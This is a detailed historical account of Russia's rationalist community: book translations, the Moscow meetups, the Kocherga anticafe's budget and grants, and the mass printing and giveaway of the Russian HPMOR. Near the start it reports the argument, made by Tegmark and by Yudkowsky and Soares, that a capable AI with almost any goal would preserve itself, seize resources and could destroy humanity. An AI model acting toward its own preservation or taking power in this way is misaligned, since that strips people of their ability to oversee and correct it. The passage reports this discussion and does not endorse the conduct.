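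Smolin's review mentions Bostrom's book only when describing how Tegmark uses the orthogonality thesis to question whether more intelligent beings will naturally come to agree about goals. Smolin explains the thesis in Russian as meaning that a mind can be умным и добрым ("clever and kind") or умным и злым ("clever and evil"). This explanation is easy to remember, but it leaves out the possibility that worries Bostrom most, a clever machine that is neither kind nor evil, like the one in MIRI's example of the ball and the hill. Smolin describes this danger elsewhere, when he reports Tegmark's view that almost any goal would lead a machine to preserve itself and seize resources.

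One of Smolin's remarks about timing, from 2020, has held up well. He wrote that one of the few outdated parts of the book was Tegmark's survey of expert opinion, in which "practically nobody" expected AI to exceed the human level within a few years. By 2020, he said, many researchers expected general AI between 2025 and 2035.

In 2021, Alpina Non-Fiction published the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) as *Совместимость* ("Compatibility"). Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, treats AI as one of several dangers to humanity's survival, along with pandemics and nuclear war. Volunteers later gave away copies of both books.

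### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies in Russian

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025) describes it as their first book for the mass market and an attempt to raise the alarm among as many people as possible. The book's website has a partial Russian translation, titled *Если кто-то его сделает, все умрут* ("If anyone makes it, everyone will die"). The press page has biographies in Russian, but all the endorsements are in English. It offers pictures of the American and British covers and names no Russian publisher.

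A second Russian title appeared in June 2026, when BB.lv, a Russian-language news site in Latvia, ran an extract and a short review of the book. It gave the title as *Если кто-то его создаст — все погибнут* ("If anyone creates it, everyone will perish"), with a subtitle meaning "Why superhuman AI will destroy us all". The subtitle follows the American edition, whereas the British edition was to be subtitled *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The extract therefore probably comes from a separate translation of the American text, which a publisher may well have commissioned. But BB.lv names no publisher or translator and does not mention a printed book, so it is unconfirmed whether anyone has published the book in Russian.

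In the extract, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that films and novels prefer wicked bosses who order their AI to make them god-emperors of the Earth. They say a realistic film about a machine that wanted something strange would be much sadder and shorter. In their view, the real difficulty is the duller one of shaping the preferences of a mind that engineers do not understand. Hiring ethicists does not help, because ethicists do not know how to do this either.

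BB.lv's reviewer praises the book's clarity, saying that a ten-year-old or a grandmother could follow it, but finds the argument less convincing. The reviewer accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of cutting corners and using faulty syllogisms, without giving an example. The reviewer may have in mind the book's ice cube analogy, which the review describes. According to the book, we can know that a superintelligence would destroy humanity without knowing how, just as we know that an ice cube in water will melt without being able to predict the path of each molecule.

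The comparison with a melting ice cube is flawed because physicists understand the laws that govern melting, but nobody has comparable laws for the behaviour of a superintelligence. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk attacking Bostrom's book, begins with another prediction that rested on known laws. In 1945, American physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, and could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. The ice cube shows that a person can sometimes be sure of an outcome without knowing the details, but whether AI is such a case depends on the rest of the book's argument.

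The book also calls for every country to stop research immediately, whereas Sergeeva reassured her listeners in 2020 that Bostrom did not want to stop it.

By this time the Russian press was covering their views without relying on a Russian edition. In September 2023 Lyubov Sokovikova wrote about Yudkowsky for the popular-science site Hi-News.ru. She remarked that people do not usually talk seriously about AI destroying humanity, and explained that he had refused to sign that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it asked for too little. By October 2026 the subject was ordinary news, and Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026) ("Chances of surviving the AI era less than 50%?") reported that month that Soares had stopped saving for retirement because he put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at more than 50%. Russia's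 digital ministry helps fund Life.ru, so at least one outlet with state money was willing to repeat the warning.

InoSMI, which translates foreign journalism into Russian, covered the same interview the next day. Both outlets relied on Business Insider, so their articles are not two independent signs of Russian interest. Life.ru accurately called the probability he gave Soares's personal estimate, but InoSMI's headline began with Подсчитано ("It has been calculated"), as if he had derived it from data. Another headline for the same InoSMI article left out the probability and attributed to him the claim that AI would destroy everyone within ten years.

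## Running meetups and a community venue in Moscow

### From a sandwich shop to Yandex's office

Most of the exercises that LessWrong recommends need more than one person. Yuu, one of the first Moscow organisers, called a meeting in May 2012 at a Subway sandwich restaurant, and five people came. They discussed their site of translated essays and made plans. In September Yuu began using an online form to collect contact details from possible members, and told the group that it should practise reasoning as well as talk about it. Eight to ten people came to each meeting that autumn.

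Vyacheslav Matyukhin, who posts on LessWrong as berekuk, joined the group in January 2013. He was a programmer at Yandex and could offer it a large room in the company's office. By Yuu's count, attendance averaged 13 in the first months of 2013. Matyukhin remembers 30 to 50 people at meetings by mid-2014.

According to *Moscow, Different Reports* (2014), the announcement for the 23 February meeting, people gathered outside the second revolving door and went in together at four o'clock, so latecomers risked missing the meeting. The programme had talks on genetics, the psychology of happiness and a book about making decisions, plus "something" about cognitive behavioural therapy that the organisers had not yet settled. Meetings sometimes went on into the night.

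At the end of 2014 the group quarrelled and several key members left. Matyukhin calls it "some drama" in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* and does not say what it was about. The quarrel also ended the group's first serious attempt to put together a reasoning workshop like CFAR's.

The Saint Petersburg group had changed its approach several times by 2018, which made its size hard to judge. Matyukhin mentions this group and the one in Yekaterinburg only briefly, and only Moscow's organisers left a detailed record.

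### Exercises and games

Few of the Moscow members spoke English well enough to attend a CFAR workshop, so the group adapted exercises for itself, with some help from CFAR's staff. One exercise tests calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right.

Yuu ran it in two blocks of ten questions. In the first, players tried to give a range that had a 90% chance of containing a number, such as the wingspan of a Boeing 737. Someone whose ranges contained only seven of the ten answers was probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated player would get seven or fewer only about 7% of the time.

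In the second block, players judged whether statements were true or false and wrote down how confident they were in each judgement. Yuu gives the example of a player who was 50% sure of one answer, 60% sure of two, 70% sure of two, 80% sure of three and 90% sure of two. The average of these ten credences was:

(0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.73

The player therefore expected to get about 7.3 answers right. Six were right and three were wrong. The remaining answer had a credence of 50%, which is a pure guess, so it counted as half:

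(6 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.65

Yuu considered 0.73 and 0.65 close enough to call the player well calibrated, but the test was too short to show much either way. Someone with perfect calibration who gave the same ten credences would score 6.5 or lower about 38% of the time by bad luck. The group would have needed roughly a hundred questions to distinguish a real gap of eight percentage points from luck. A reader from another city's group objected that ten questions were too few and said that group used 20 to 30, which is still too few to detect a gap of this size.

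The exercise was probably more useful as practice than as measurement. Yuu taught players to check a range by imagining two bets for the same prize. In the first, the player wins if the true answer falls inside the range. In the second, the player has a 90% chance of winning regardless of the answer. A player who prefers the second bet is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it. Yuu noticed that people did worse with ranges than with true-or-false statements.

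The group also tried to get members to bet on their beliefs. Members quickly got bored with prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares in possible outcomes. The organisers then invented a currency for bets between two people, called the "yudcoin" after Yudkowsky. At each meeting they issued a new supply, using something cheap such as buttons, rubber bands or tubes of pasta.

Alexander230's *Custom games that involve skills related to rationality* describes three games that members of the Moscow group made. In Fallacymania, some players argue for a position using the logical fallacies on their cards, and the others try to name each fallacy from a printed sheet. In Tower of Chaos, players work out a secret rule about how people may stand on a Twister mat by placing people on it and learning whether the arrangement is allowed. Scientific Discovery is a similar guessing game with small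 objects, adapted from the game Zendo.

In the two guessing games, players do badly if they make the common mistake of testing only arrangements they expect to pass. Suppose the rule is that somebody must have a hand on red, and a player suspects that it has to be a right hand. Every arrangement with a right hand on red will pass, and each success will seem to support the wrong rule. The player will discover the error only by trying a left hand instead, expecting the arrangement to fail.

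Fallacymania also drew rare outside comment on the Moscow group. In April 2015 two members of the Tel Aviv LessWrong group met some of the Russian organisers. Valadarsky (2015), in *Bias*, called the meeting "fascinating" in a message to the group's mailing list and proposed adapting the game for its board game nights. Matyukhin sent the Russian rules the next day, and Alexander230 translated them into English within a week. Valadarsky had no stake in the Moscow group, but the praise was based on one meeting with its organisers, not on attending its events.

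### Opening an anticafe

Matyukhin and Pion Gaibaryan started planning a permanent venue at the end of 2014. Gaibaryan had a master's degree in philosophy from the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, and had recently given up a doctorate there because of illness. She told the story in HSE's *Pion Gaybaryan on Philosophy and Success*, an undated interview that seems to be from the venue's first year or so. The Moscow readers had been meeting wherever they could. One evening over tea, she and Matyukhin decided to find them a place and went to look for a building. She drew up a plan of what to spend and why, which she said was "in tatters from the very beginning".

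They rented a semi-basement in August 2015 and opened it to the public in September. They named it Kocherga ("fireplace poker") after the poker that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein is supposed to have waved at Karl Popper during an argument in Cambridge in 1946.

Kocherga was an anticafe, a kind of business that Muscovites already knew. Michigan Public's *Rubles For Minutes, Not Mochas, At Russian Cafe Chain* (2013) describes an early one, Tsiferblat ("Clockface"). Customers took an old alarm clock from a cabinet when they arrived, and staff noted the time. They paid two roubles a minute for the first hour and one rouble a minute for the next four, up to a maximum of about $12. Coffee, biscuits, Wi-Fi and board games were free. Tsiferblat, founded by Ivan Meetin, had nine branches in Russia and Ukraine by January 2013, and competitors were already attracting customers with pop music and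 video games. That September, The Moscow Times' *Anti-Cafes Develop As Outlets for Youth* (2013) reported that the number of anticafes in Moscow was growing.

The model suited a club in some ways. Visitors could stay all evening without feeling they ought to order something, and the organisers could run events without selling tickets. The fee also kept people from using the place as a free office. Matyukhin compared Kocherga with REACH, a community space that rationalists ran in Berkeley, California. He thought a free room in Moscow would soon fill with people looking for somewhere to work, and he would have to find another way to keep them out. Unlike REACH, Kocherga did not let people sleep there, because it had no shower and the residents upstairs might have taken it for an illegal hostel and had it evicted.

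The venue had four rooms totalling 106 square metres. The largest held 20 people comfortably and up to 40 when necessary, so the community could no longer hold meetings as large as the biggest ones at Yandex. The founders gave another room a theme based on *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about logic, art and music. A third already had Chinese-style wallpaper, so they named it the Chinese Room, after a thought experiment about whether a computer can understand language. They fitted the smallest with powerful lamps, because they had read that bright light could relieve depression and Gaibaryan thought many of their visitors suffered from it.

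Gaibaryan said she and Matyukhin had watched the group before opening, and that many members were introverted and some partly autistic. The founders tried to make it easier for them to talk to strangers. Visitors could wear badges with letters showing which kinds of contact they were open to, and a red letter meant the wearer wanted to be left alone.

### Choosing what to host

By the summer of 2018, Kocherga was hosting 40 to 50 public events a month. The smaller ones drew three to five people and the larger ones 20 to 30. A typical week began with a class on premortems (imagining that a plan has failed and asking why) and a seminar on combinatorics. Later in the week, people played games, discussed the Sequences and practiced nonviolent communication, a method of talking through conflicts. The regular LessWrong meetup was on Sunday.

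The most popular event was "street epistemology", which drew about 20 people every week. One person states a belief and rates their confidence in it from zero to a hundred. A partner then asks why they believe it and what might change their mind. Two community members had suggested it in 2017. Matyukhin thought it attracted more people than the Sequences did because its usual subjects, religion and pseudoscience, were familiar to anyone who had spent time among sceptics.

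Kocherga turned away art classes, poetry evenings and yoga unless somebody from the community was organising them. Matyukhin says he had the same argument dozens of times with people who wanted more popular events and feared that the venue would close without them. He replied that he needed a "Schelling fence", a line people agree on in advance so that they don't give way little by little. Each poetry evening would bring in some money, but after enough of them Kocherga would be an ordinary anticafe, and the people it was meant for would have no reason to choose it.

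He could see that some other anticafes survived by charging as little as possible and packing schoolchildren into noisy rooms with video games. Kocherga avoided games consoles for a long time but compromised a little, and by 2018 it had two PlayStations.

The policy probably reduced the number of visitors, though nobody knows by how much. It did not isolate the club, however. Well-known Moscow science popularisers lectured there, often without a fee, and the venue hosted a critical thinking conference in 2018. Matyukhin hoped that some people who came for the science lectures would later join the rationalists. He admitted that core members' poor social skills put some newcomers off, but said he would still rather have someone good at mathematics and awkward with people than the reverse.

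*Moscow* (2017), an announcement for a meeting that January, says that most members had not found the meetups through the English-language site LessWrong, but that those who had were very likely to fit in. The organisers therefore kept posting notices there, though they no longer translated them in full.

As the number of events grew, Matyukhin automated much of the work. He wrote a program that announced each event on three websites and made a picture for it, which reduced the job from 20 or 30 minutes to about five. At 45 events a month, this saved 11 to 19 hours. He also made an online page where visitors chose between pairs of biscuits, and enjoyed analysing the results with statistical models. Other members took over many of the events. By 2018 the Sunday meetups ran without his help, and someone else taught the weekly rationality class that he had led for two years.

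### The workshops

Kocherga was originally created to run workshops. The organisers taught their first in 2016, and by August 2018 more than 150 people had taken either a two-day workshop or a three-week course with the same material. Each session had between six and fifteen participants. The organisers also ran workshops for companies, a workshop in Saint Petersburg, and a two-week programme at a summer camp.

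On the first day, students learned "goal factoring", which means listing the purposes of an activity and looking for better ways to achieve each one. Someone who goes to the gym for company and health might do better joining a football team. Students also learned to carry out premortems, and to imagine a plan in detail and notice whether they expected it to work. For mathematics, they learned to calculate an option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, and then to choose the option with the highest total. The instructors taught this alongside prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, including their tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

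The second day was more about habits and motives. Students made trigger-action plans, such as "when I put down my keys, I will check tomorrow's calendar". They looked for why they were reluctant to do particular tasks, and practised talking through a conflict between two of their own desires as if two people were arguing. They also studied probability, including Bayes' theorem.

The instructors based this course mostly on blog posts about CFAR's techniques and on the original psychological research. Matyukhin had never attended a CFAR workshop. In the winter before he wrote his retrospective, he got CFAR's handbook from a former participant and found that the two courses covered the same subjects and did not contradict each other. This is only weak evidence that the teaching was similar, because he was comparing his own work with a written outline.

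It is also unclear whether the workshops helped. Matyukhin says that Kocherga changed many people's lives, and that people found jobs and partners through it. He gives no before-and-after measurements of graduates, and he was still planning to work out how to study effects on people's lives. Sales are the only hard evidence that students valued the course. In 2018 he raised the price of a workshop from $160 to $320 (20,000 roubles) and did not notice a significant fall in demand. One or two students at each workshop paid nothing or received a large discount.

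### The budget

Matyukhin's August 2018 appeal for donations included a full monthly budget, which shows how far Kocherga was from supporting itself.

| Monthly item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Rent | 3,500 |
| Salaries of the receptionists and a manager | 1,700 |
| Matyukhin's living costs | 1,000 |
| Taxes | 900 |
| Coffee, biscuits and other supplies | 800 |
| Repairs and new equipment | 500 |
| Cleaning | 300 |
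| **Total costs** | **8,700** |
| Income from visitors' time | 5,000–5,500 |
| Income from workshops and other training | 1,500–3,500 |
| **Total income** | **6,000–9,000** |

He took no salary, and half of the $1,000 for his living costs went on his own rent. Total income could be as low as $6,000 because some months had no workshop.

Visitors paid 2.5 roubles a minute, or about four cents, and made about 1,000 visits a month. The average visit therefore brought in about $5.25 and lasted a little over two hours:

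$5.25 / $0.04 per minute ≈ 131 minutes

The true average was probably somewhat longer, because members received small discounts and regular visitors could buy a monthly pass for $40 to $80.

More visits would have reduced the losses, but each visitor also consumed about 80 cents' worth of coffee, biscuits and other supplies. That leaves $4.45 from each visit to pay for everything else, which cost $7,900 a month. If W is the month's income from workshops, the number of visits needed to break even is:

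visits = (7,900 − W) / 4.45

| Workshop income in the month | Visits needed | Visits needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,780 | 59 |
| $1,500 | about 1,440 | 48 |
| $3,500 | about 990 | 33 |

Kocherga had 1,000 visits a month, or 33 a day, and at that level it could break even only in its best months for workshops. About eleven workshop students paying full price would bring in $3,500. Without workshops, Kocherga would have needed nearly 80% more visitors to break even, but the air conditioning in its basement was already inadequate when it was busy. Matyukhin could not afford a better system, which would have cost about $5,000.

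Gaibaryan had reached similar conclusions earlier. She told HSE that rent, wages and bills came to about 300,000 roubles a month, and that the venue, which then charged two roubles a minute, needed 50 visitors a day to cover them. Her figures imply an average visit of an hour and forty minutes. She called Kocherga "an anti-business" and thought it could make money only from paid training and lectures.

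The low price was a problem for every anticafe. Matyukhin estimated that an ordinary café earned about $10 an hour from each customer, while an anticafe earned $2 to $2.50. Both rented the same kinds of premises, so an anticafe needed at least four times as many customers at a time to earn as much.

Matyukhin paid the initial costs and most of the losses himself. He had received stock options from Yandex worth between $50,000 and $100,000, and said this money was why Kocherga had lasted three years. The sum is plausible, since he considered a monthly loss of $1,500 normal in 2017, and three years at that rate would come to $54,000, before the cost of opening. A crowdfunding campaign in 2017 raised another $7,000.

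By August 2018 the savings were almost gone. Kocherga was losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month, and Matyukhin thought it had two or three months of cash left at most. At some points in the month it had no cash at all. As a sole proprietor he was personally responsible for its debts. The landlord was trying to sell the premises, and Matyukhin could not afford to buy them or to move. He believed Kocherga could become profitable within months, but added that he had been overconfident about this in each of the previous two years.

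He wrote that $1,000 a month in donations would greatly improve the venue's chances and $2,000 would make its survival fairly safe. Readers praised the post, and three of them mentioned pledges of $20, $30 and $50 in the comments. Those pledges came to $100 a month, which was less than a day's rent, though others may have given without saying so.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grant

The obvious next step was to ask effective altruist funders, but Matyukhin worried that they might not be able to support Kocherga, since it was a business and non-profits in Russia could be "politically complicated". A commenter assured him that most recipients of such grants were private individuals.

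In December 2018 Matyukhin applied to a programme for building local EA communities, which turned him down and asked him to apply again. He decided not to, because its next round was small and he did not want to compete with the separate EA Russia team. The EA Meta Fund, which pays for projects that help the movement grow, was not interested either. He described these refusals in the comments on *Kocherga's leaflet*, a February 2019 post about a leaflet he had designed for people collecting their printed copies of HPMOR from the venue. The post ended by appealing again for donations because Kocherga was "still financially troubled". A member of the Long-Term Future Fund's committee saw it and suggested that he apply to that fund, which he had thought was not relevant to him.

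The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $50,000 in March, out of $875,150 paid to 21 recipients in that round. Oliver Habryka explained the case for Kocherga in *April 2019* (2019), the committee's account of its choices. He thought the Russian community's surprising size suggested that some of its organisers were competent, and he noted that it had translated the Sequences, printed HPMOR and opened a venue. He was especially pleased that Kocherga emphasised careful thinking and had drawn on CFAR's work.

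In his application, Matyukhin argued that small EA groups that met once a month could not grow into much larger, more productive communities without better organisation and software. He wanted Kocherga to work out how to do this and become a model for other cities. He planned to hire two more people, improve the workshops and build a website where members could arrange private meetings. He also thought growing too fast was dangerous, because it could produce a large group of people who called themselves effective altruists but didn't share the movement's values.

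Habryka had doubts about this turn towards EA. In Habryka's view, some local groups that had made a similar change had come to care less about good reasoning, and Kocherga's concern for good reasoning was what made it attractive. Habryka also knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, though the language barrier might explain that. Most progress on the fund's priority subjects would probably happen in English, so Habryka hoped the grant would help talented Russians connect with groups abroad. Habryka wanted to talk to the organisers and learn more about the community before making more grants of this kind.

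Habryka made an important error in this explanation when he called Kocherga "financially self-sustaining" and said, citing Matyukhin's retrospective, that it had been largely self-sufficient for four years. It had been open for three and a half years, and in that retrospective Matyukhin reported monthly losses that he had been paying from his savings. A month before the grant, he repeated that it was in trouble. Directly above the claim, Habryka himself quotes the application's request for money to cover current expenses "until we become profitable on our own".

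Habryka may have meant only that visitors and students paid most of the bills, which was true. Even in a poor month they covered at least two thirds of the costs, a share few community projects could have matched. But a donor who read the explanation would have thought the fund was helping a stable business expand, when much of the money was needed to keep it open. At the losses Matyukhin had reported, $50,000 would have lasted 17 to 50 months if he had hired nobody.

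### Closure and the move online

Kocherga closed its premises during the COVID pandemic and moved its events to Zoom. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021), which followed up on the fund's past recipients, includes Matyukhin's account of the grant. He said the money had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it became financially independent and continued online. He had felt somewhat burnt out but had become more optimistic about the good Kocherga was doing.

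Matyukhin's 2018 budget suggests why independence may have come only after the venue closed. Without rent, cleaning, refreshments and repairs, monthly costs would have fallen from $8,700 to $3,600, and further without receptionists. Workshops alone had been bringing in up to $3,500. Kocherga held some paid training online, but he did not say how much it earned.

Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected", along with four others out of the 23 in the evaluation. Six did better, six did worse, and for the other six there was too little information to judge. Sempere briefly searched the internet and the movement's forums, and in this case also had an exchange with Matyukhin. Kocherga's site was in Russian, and Sempere noted that the grant was difficult for a non-Russian to evaluate, so the rating depends mostly on what Matyukhin said. It also compares the result with what the funders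 could have expected, so it does not measure how much good the $50,000 did. Sempere thought the case for Kocherga's impact was about the same as it had been three years earlier.

Activity had not fallen much. Matyukhin reported 8 to 12 events a week in 2021, or roughly 35 to 50 a month, compared with 40 to 50 at the venue in 2018. There were 100 to 120 registrations a week, close to the 100 weekly attendees that Habryka had mentioned in 2019. But some people who register for an online event never attend, and Zoom could not replace a place where people came to work or talk without attending an event.

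The Sequences reading club was one of the activities that continued. Its later notes, Kocherga's *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong"), run from August 2020 to February 2022. Members wrote them for their own use, so they provide a record of the club independent of any fundraising appeal. The notes for each session usually summarize an essay, then give the group's questions and objections.

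In the first session, members read an essay in which Scott Alexander argues that people should not lie or abuse their opponents even for a good cause, partly because liberal societies have done so well by following such rules. Someone pointed out that his examples of the left's victories stop at the Second World War and ignore the later growth of the right. Twelve days later, the club discussed two essays about how admirers of rationality can go wrong. According to one, people who spend their time laughing at homeopaths learn to think irrationality is obvious and affects only other people.

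In August 2021, a session discussed Alexander's claim that reasoned argument is an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for whoever is right, while violence works equally well for both sides. The members were not entirely convinced. Some thought that when two people merely throw facts at each other, the facts favor the side that is right no more than violence would. Another objection was that a judgement such as "Brexit is bad" is not a fact and does not follow from facts alone.

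That December they read several essays by Nate Soares on how to work hard without being driven by guilt. Soares advises readers to be kind to the "monkey" inside them, which is doing its best. One member answered that trying is no reason for kindness, since a person either succeeds or does not. Another warned that people who feel responsible for the whole world and cannot be gentle with themselves may become apathetic.

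The last entry is an outline for a lecture on *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, dated 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. It covers cognitive biases, ways to find one's own false beliefs and the difficulty of discussing politics. The final topic is how to create a friendly AI, with a note that it is naive to expect an AI to come and put things in order.

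## Printing Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality and giving it away

In the summer of 2018, while Kocherga was running out of money, Mikhail Samin and about 200 helpers were raising $175,000 to print HPMOR in Russian. At Matyukhin's rate of spending, that sum would have kept the venue open for 20 months. Samin could ask a much larger audience for money, because volunteers had put the novel online in Russian years earlier and many of its readers knew little about LessWrong.

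### The translators

Yudkowsky's *More Info*, a page on the novel's website, credits 24 people with the Russian translation, most of them by username. One is Yuliy, probably the organiser who also looked after LessWrong.ru. When they were listed, they had reached chapter 101 of an eventual 122. The French and Italian translations had also reached that chapter, so it was probably the latest one Yudkowsky had published. If so, these entries date from before March 2015, when he finished the novel.

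The Russian team was translating a serial as it came out, without knowing how the story would end or which details would matter later. The French and Italian versions each had a single translator, who could at least choose the vocabulary alone. The Russian team later completed its translation.

One member of the team recalled that they often couldn't find a Russian equivalent for a term, especially in psychology. Yudkowsky called one group of chapters "Taboo Tradeoffs", a phrase psychologists use for exchanges that people consider wrong even to think about, such as trading a life for money. In the novel, Harry pays another pupil's father to keep Hermione out of the wizards' prison. The team asked people who had studied psychology how to translate the phrase. Leaving it in English would have worked poorly because English words do not take Russian case endings.

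### The 2018 campaign

Samin had previously led the Russian Pastafarian Church, part of a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and had published its gospel in Russian. On 17 July 2018 he opened a campaign on the crowdfunding site Planeta.ru to raise 1.086 million roubles (about $17,000) and print 1,000 copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The campaign reached that goal within 30 hours. By 30 September, 7,278 people had given 11.4 million roubles, and Samin eventually printed 21,000 copies.

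Each copy is a set of three hardbacks of about 630 pages. Lin Lobaryov, a former chief editor of the science fiction magazine *Mir Fantastiki*, compiled them, and Yudkowsky wrote a new introduction. The original target was equivalent to 1,086 roubles a set. The final sum came to about 543 roubles, or a little over $8, per set printed, probably because a print run 21 times as large spread the fixed costs of preparing the book over many more copies.

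The organisers later wrote that they had broken the record for Russian crowdfunding. Their announcement is available in machine-translated English as prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking*. The news site Meduza also reported the record in October 2018. The organisers do not mention that a campaign for a Russian edition of the board game *Gloomhaven* overtook theirs one day later.

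Copyright determined what Samin could do with the money. Yudkowsky lets readers borrow anything from his fan fiction, but he could not give away J. K. Rowling's rights in her characters. Eksmo, a large Russian publisher, asked to publish the novel commercially, but Rowling and her agents refused. Yudkowsky had also rejected removing the Harry Potter setting and selling the result as an original story, because many scenes make sense only to readers who know Rowling's books.

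The edition therefore had to be non-commercial. Samin promised to spend at least as much on books and postage as the campaign had collected. His backers took about 11,000 sets. He could not keep the remaining money as profit, which is probably why he spent it on another 10,000 sets that he was not allowed to sell.

Samin also arranged for the Anti-Corruption Foundation, set up by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, to help audit the campaign and make sure it was non-commercial. He adds that Navalny's brother had read the novel in prison. Meduza reported the foundation's role at the time. Samin does not say what the foundation examined or found, so the arrangement shows only that he was willing to let outsiders look at the accounts.

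### Collecting the books at Kocherga

Kocherga was the main collection point in Moscow. Matyukhin reports in *Kocherga's leaflet* that the venue gave out about 5,000 sets to 3,000 people. So nearly half of the backers' copies, some 15,000 hardbacks, passed through its basement.

These visitors had liked the novel enough to pay for a printed copy, but most of them knew little about LessWrong or effective altruism (EA). Matyukhin designed a folded leaflet about Kocherga, rationality and EA, and included one with each set.

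The leaflet was playful. In the Russian version, the capital letters in the list of Kocherga's activities spelled out "cthulhu fhtagn", part of a chant to a sleeping monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The leaflet also had a graph of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly on a test to overestimate how well they did. Matyukhin later spent an hour translating the leaflet into English and offered the design file to groups in other cities.

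He calls the reaction "quite positive" but does not say how many people came back. If each of the 3,000 had returned for one average visit, Kocherga would have earned about $13,000 after paying for their coffee and biscuits, enough to cover four to thirteen months of losses at the 2018 rate. But Matyukhin was still appealing for donations in February 2019, so the leaflet had not brought in enough regular customers to rescue the venue. It may have led people to read the translated essays instead, which would not have added to Kocherga's income.

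### Olympiad winners and libraries

During the campaign, Samin had promised sets to school and university students who won olympiads. He began sending them only in December 2022, more than four years later. He had also wanted to give each winner a printed Russian edition of the 80,000 Hours careers guide, but the translation came out only electronically. By the end of 2022 he was in a hurry, partly because of a new law on what books in Russia could contain.

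Samin chose olympiad winners because he thought they were unusually able and likely to pass the novel on to able friends. He expected HPMOR to give them some of the outlook and values of effective altruism. They would then receive emails about 80,000 Hours and particular causes, and he expected some of them to go on to work on one of those causes. He believed that most effective altruists from Russia had joined the movement this way, though this claim rests on anecdote.

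He also hoped to reach future AI researchers. He thought that if more people in Russian machine learning understood the alignment problem, they might help prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race. One of his ideas was to have the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading place to study machine learning in Russia, give hundreds of sets to its students.

Winners at school or university could request a set through a short form. According to the text on prog.world, sets were to arrive by courier within days in Russia, or by post within weeks abroad. The page links to the free online version for everyone else. It also lists recommendations from a coach of Moscow's olympiad mathematics team, a literary critic, and Dmitry Vetrov, who led a research group on Bayesian methods at HSE. Another is from the science populariser Alexander Panchin, whose name appears as the feminine "Alexandra Panchina"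 because the translation program misread a Russian case ending.

Winners in mathematics and computer science could also get a copy of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. About 250 of the first 400 recipients asked for it. Samin later added Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A request for a free book is a weak sign of interest, but it suggests that many of these students were willing to read nonfiction about AI risk.

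Samin has published figures for the copies at three points:

| Sets of HPMOR | Winter 2022–23 | August 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to backers | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Sent to olympiad winners | 400 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Sent to libraries | not given | over 1,000 | 2,126 |
| Sent to computing students | not given | hundreds | not given |
| Left over | 8,000–9,000 | over 7,000 | about 6,000 |

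The January 2025 numbers fit together well:

11,000 + 1,500 + 2,126 = 14,626

Samin puts the total at about 15,000, and the sets for computing students would account for most of the difference. Subtracting that total from 21,000 leaves the 6,000 he reports. The figures in the first column match less closely, since 21,000 less 11,400 is 9,600, but he may have set aside copies for winners he expected to apply soon. All these figures are Samin's own, and the 5,000 sets collected at Kocherga are the only part of the distribution that another organiser describes.

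Samin guessed early on that 800 to 1,000 winners would ask for the novel. Eventually 1,500 did, including more than 60 IMO and IOI medallists. But demand from winners seems to have been nearly exhausted by the summer of 2024. Over the next five months, about 100 more sets went to winners and roughly 1,100 to libraries. Samin called sending books to random libraries "cool" but hoped somebody would think of a better use for them.

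Other suggestions for giving out copies made little progress. Samin knew of no EA groups at Russian universities, and the city groups that had given out copies no longer existed. He doubted that there were any Harry Potter conventions in Russia, and thought a stall at one would do less good than giving the novel to every science student who wanted it. The stock fell by about 1,000 copies between August 2024 and January 2025. At that pace, the remaining 6,000 would last until the middle of 2027. The January 2025 count is the latest, so it is unclear whether he has kept up that pace.

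Samin initially expected to pay $5 to $10 to deliver a set of books within Russia and $40 to $100 to send one abroad. By January 2025 the average delivery cost was around $5. The campaign money had run out by then, and the organisers had spent about 2.2 million roubles of their own (roughly $22,000 to $34,000, depending on the exchange rate when they paid) on postage and on discounted copies of the other two books.

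Delivering the remaining 6,000 sets inside Russia would cost about $30,000 more. The organisers could not cover this by selling some of the sets. They also could not offer sets to people who donated to effective altruist charities, because Russian residents could no longer send money abroad.

### Mikhail Yagudin's $28,000 proposal

In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin of EA Russia proposed a similar plan, which people still confuse with Samin's. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give copies of HPMOR as prizes at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in Saint Petersburg. Habryka recommended the grant in the same round as Kocherga's, but a private donor paid for the plan instead.

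The plan was to give 650 copies, at about $43 each, to contestants from many countries, few of whom could have read the Russian translation. Habryka described all 650 recipients as medallists because they had got far enough to take part, but only about half of the contestants at an International Mathematical Olympiad win a medal.

Habryka supported the plan partly because he thought, from his own observations, that the novel improved how its readers reasoned. He also thought that the contests selected strongly for intelligence, and that teenagers who had not yet chosen a university were free to change direction. He considered the team's ability to carry out the plan the weakest part of his case. He did not know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him, but was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning for mathematically gifted teenagers,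 and with the team behind the Russian printing of HPMOR.

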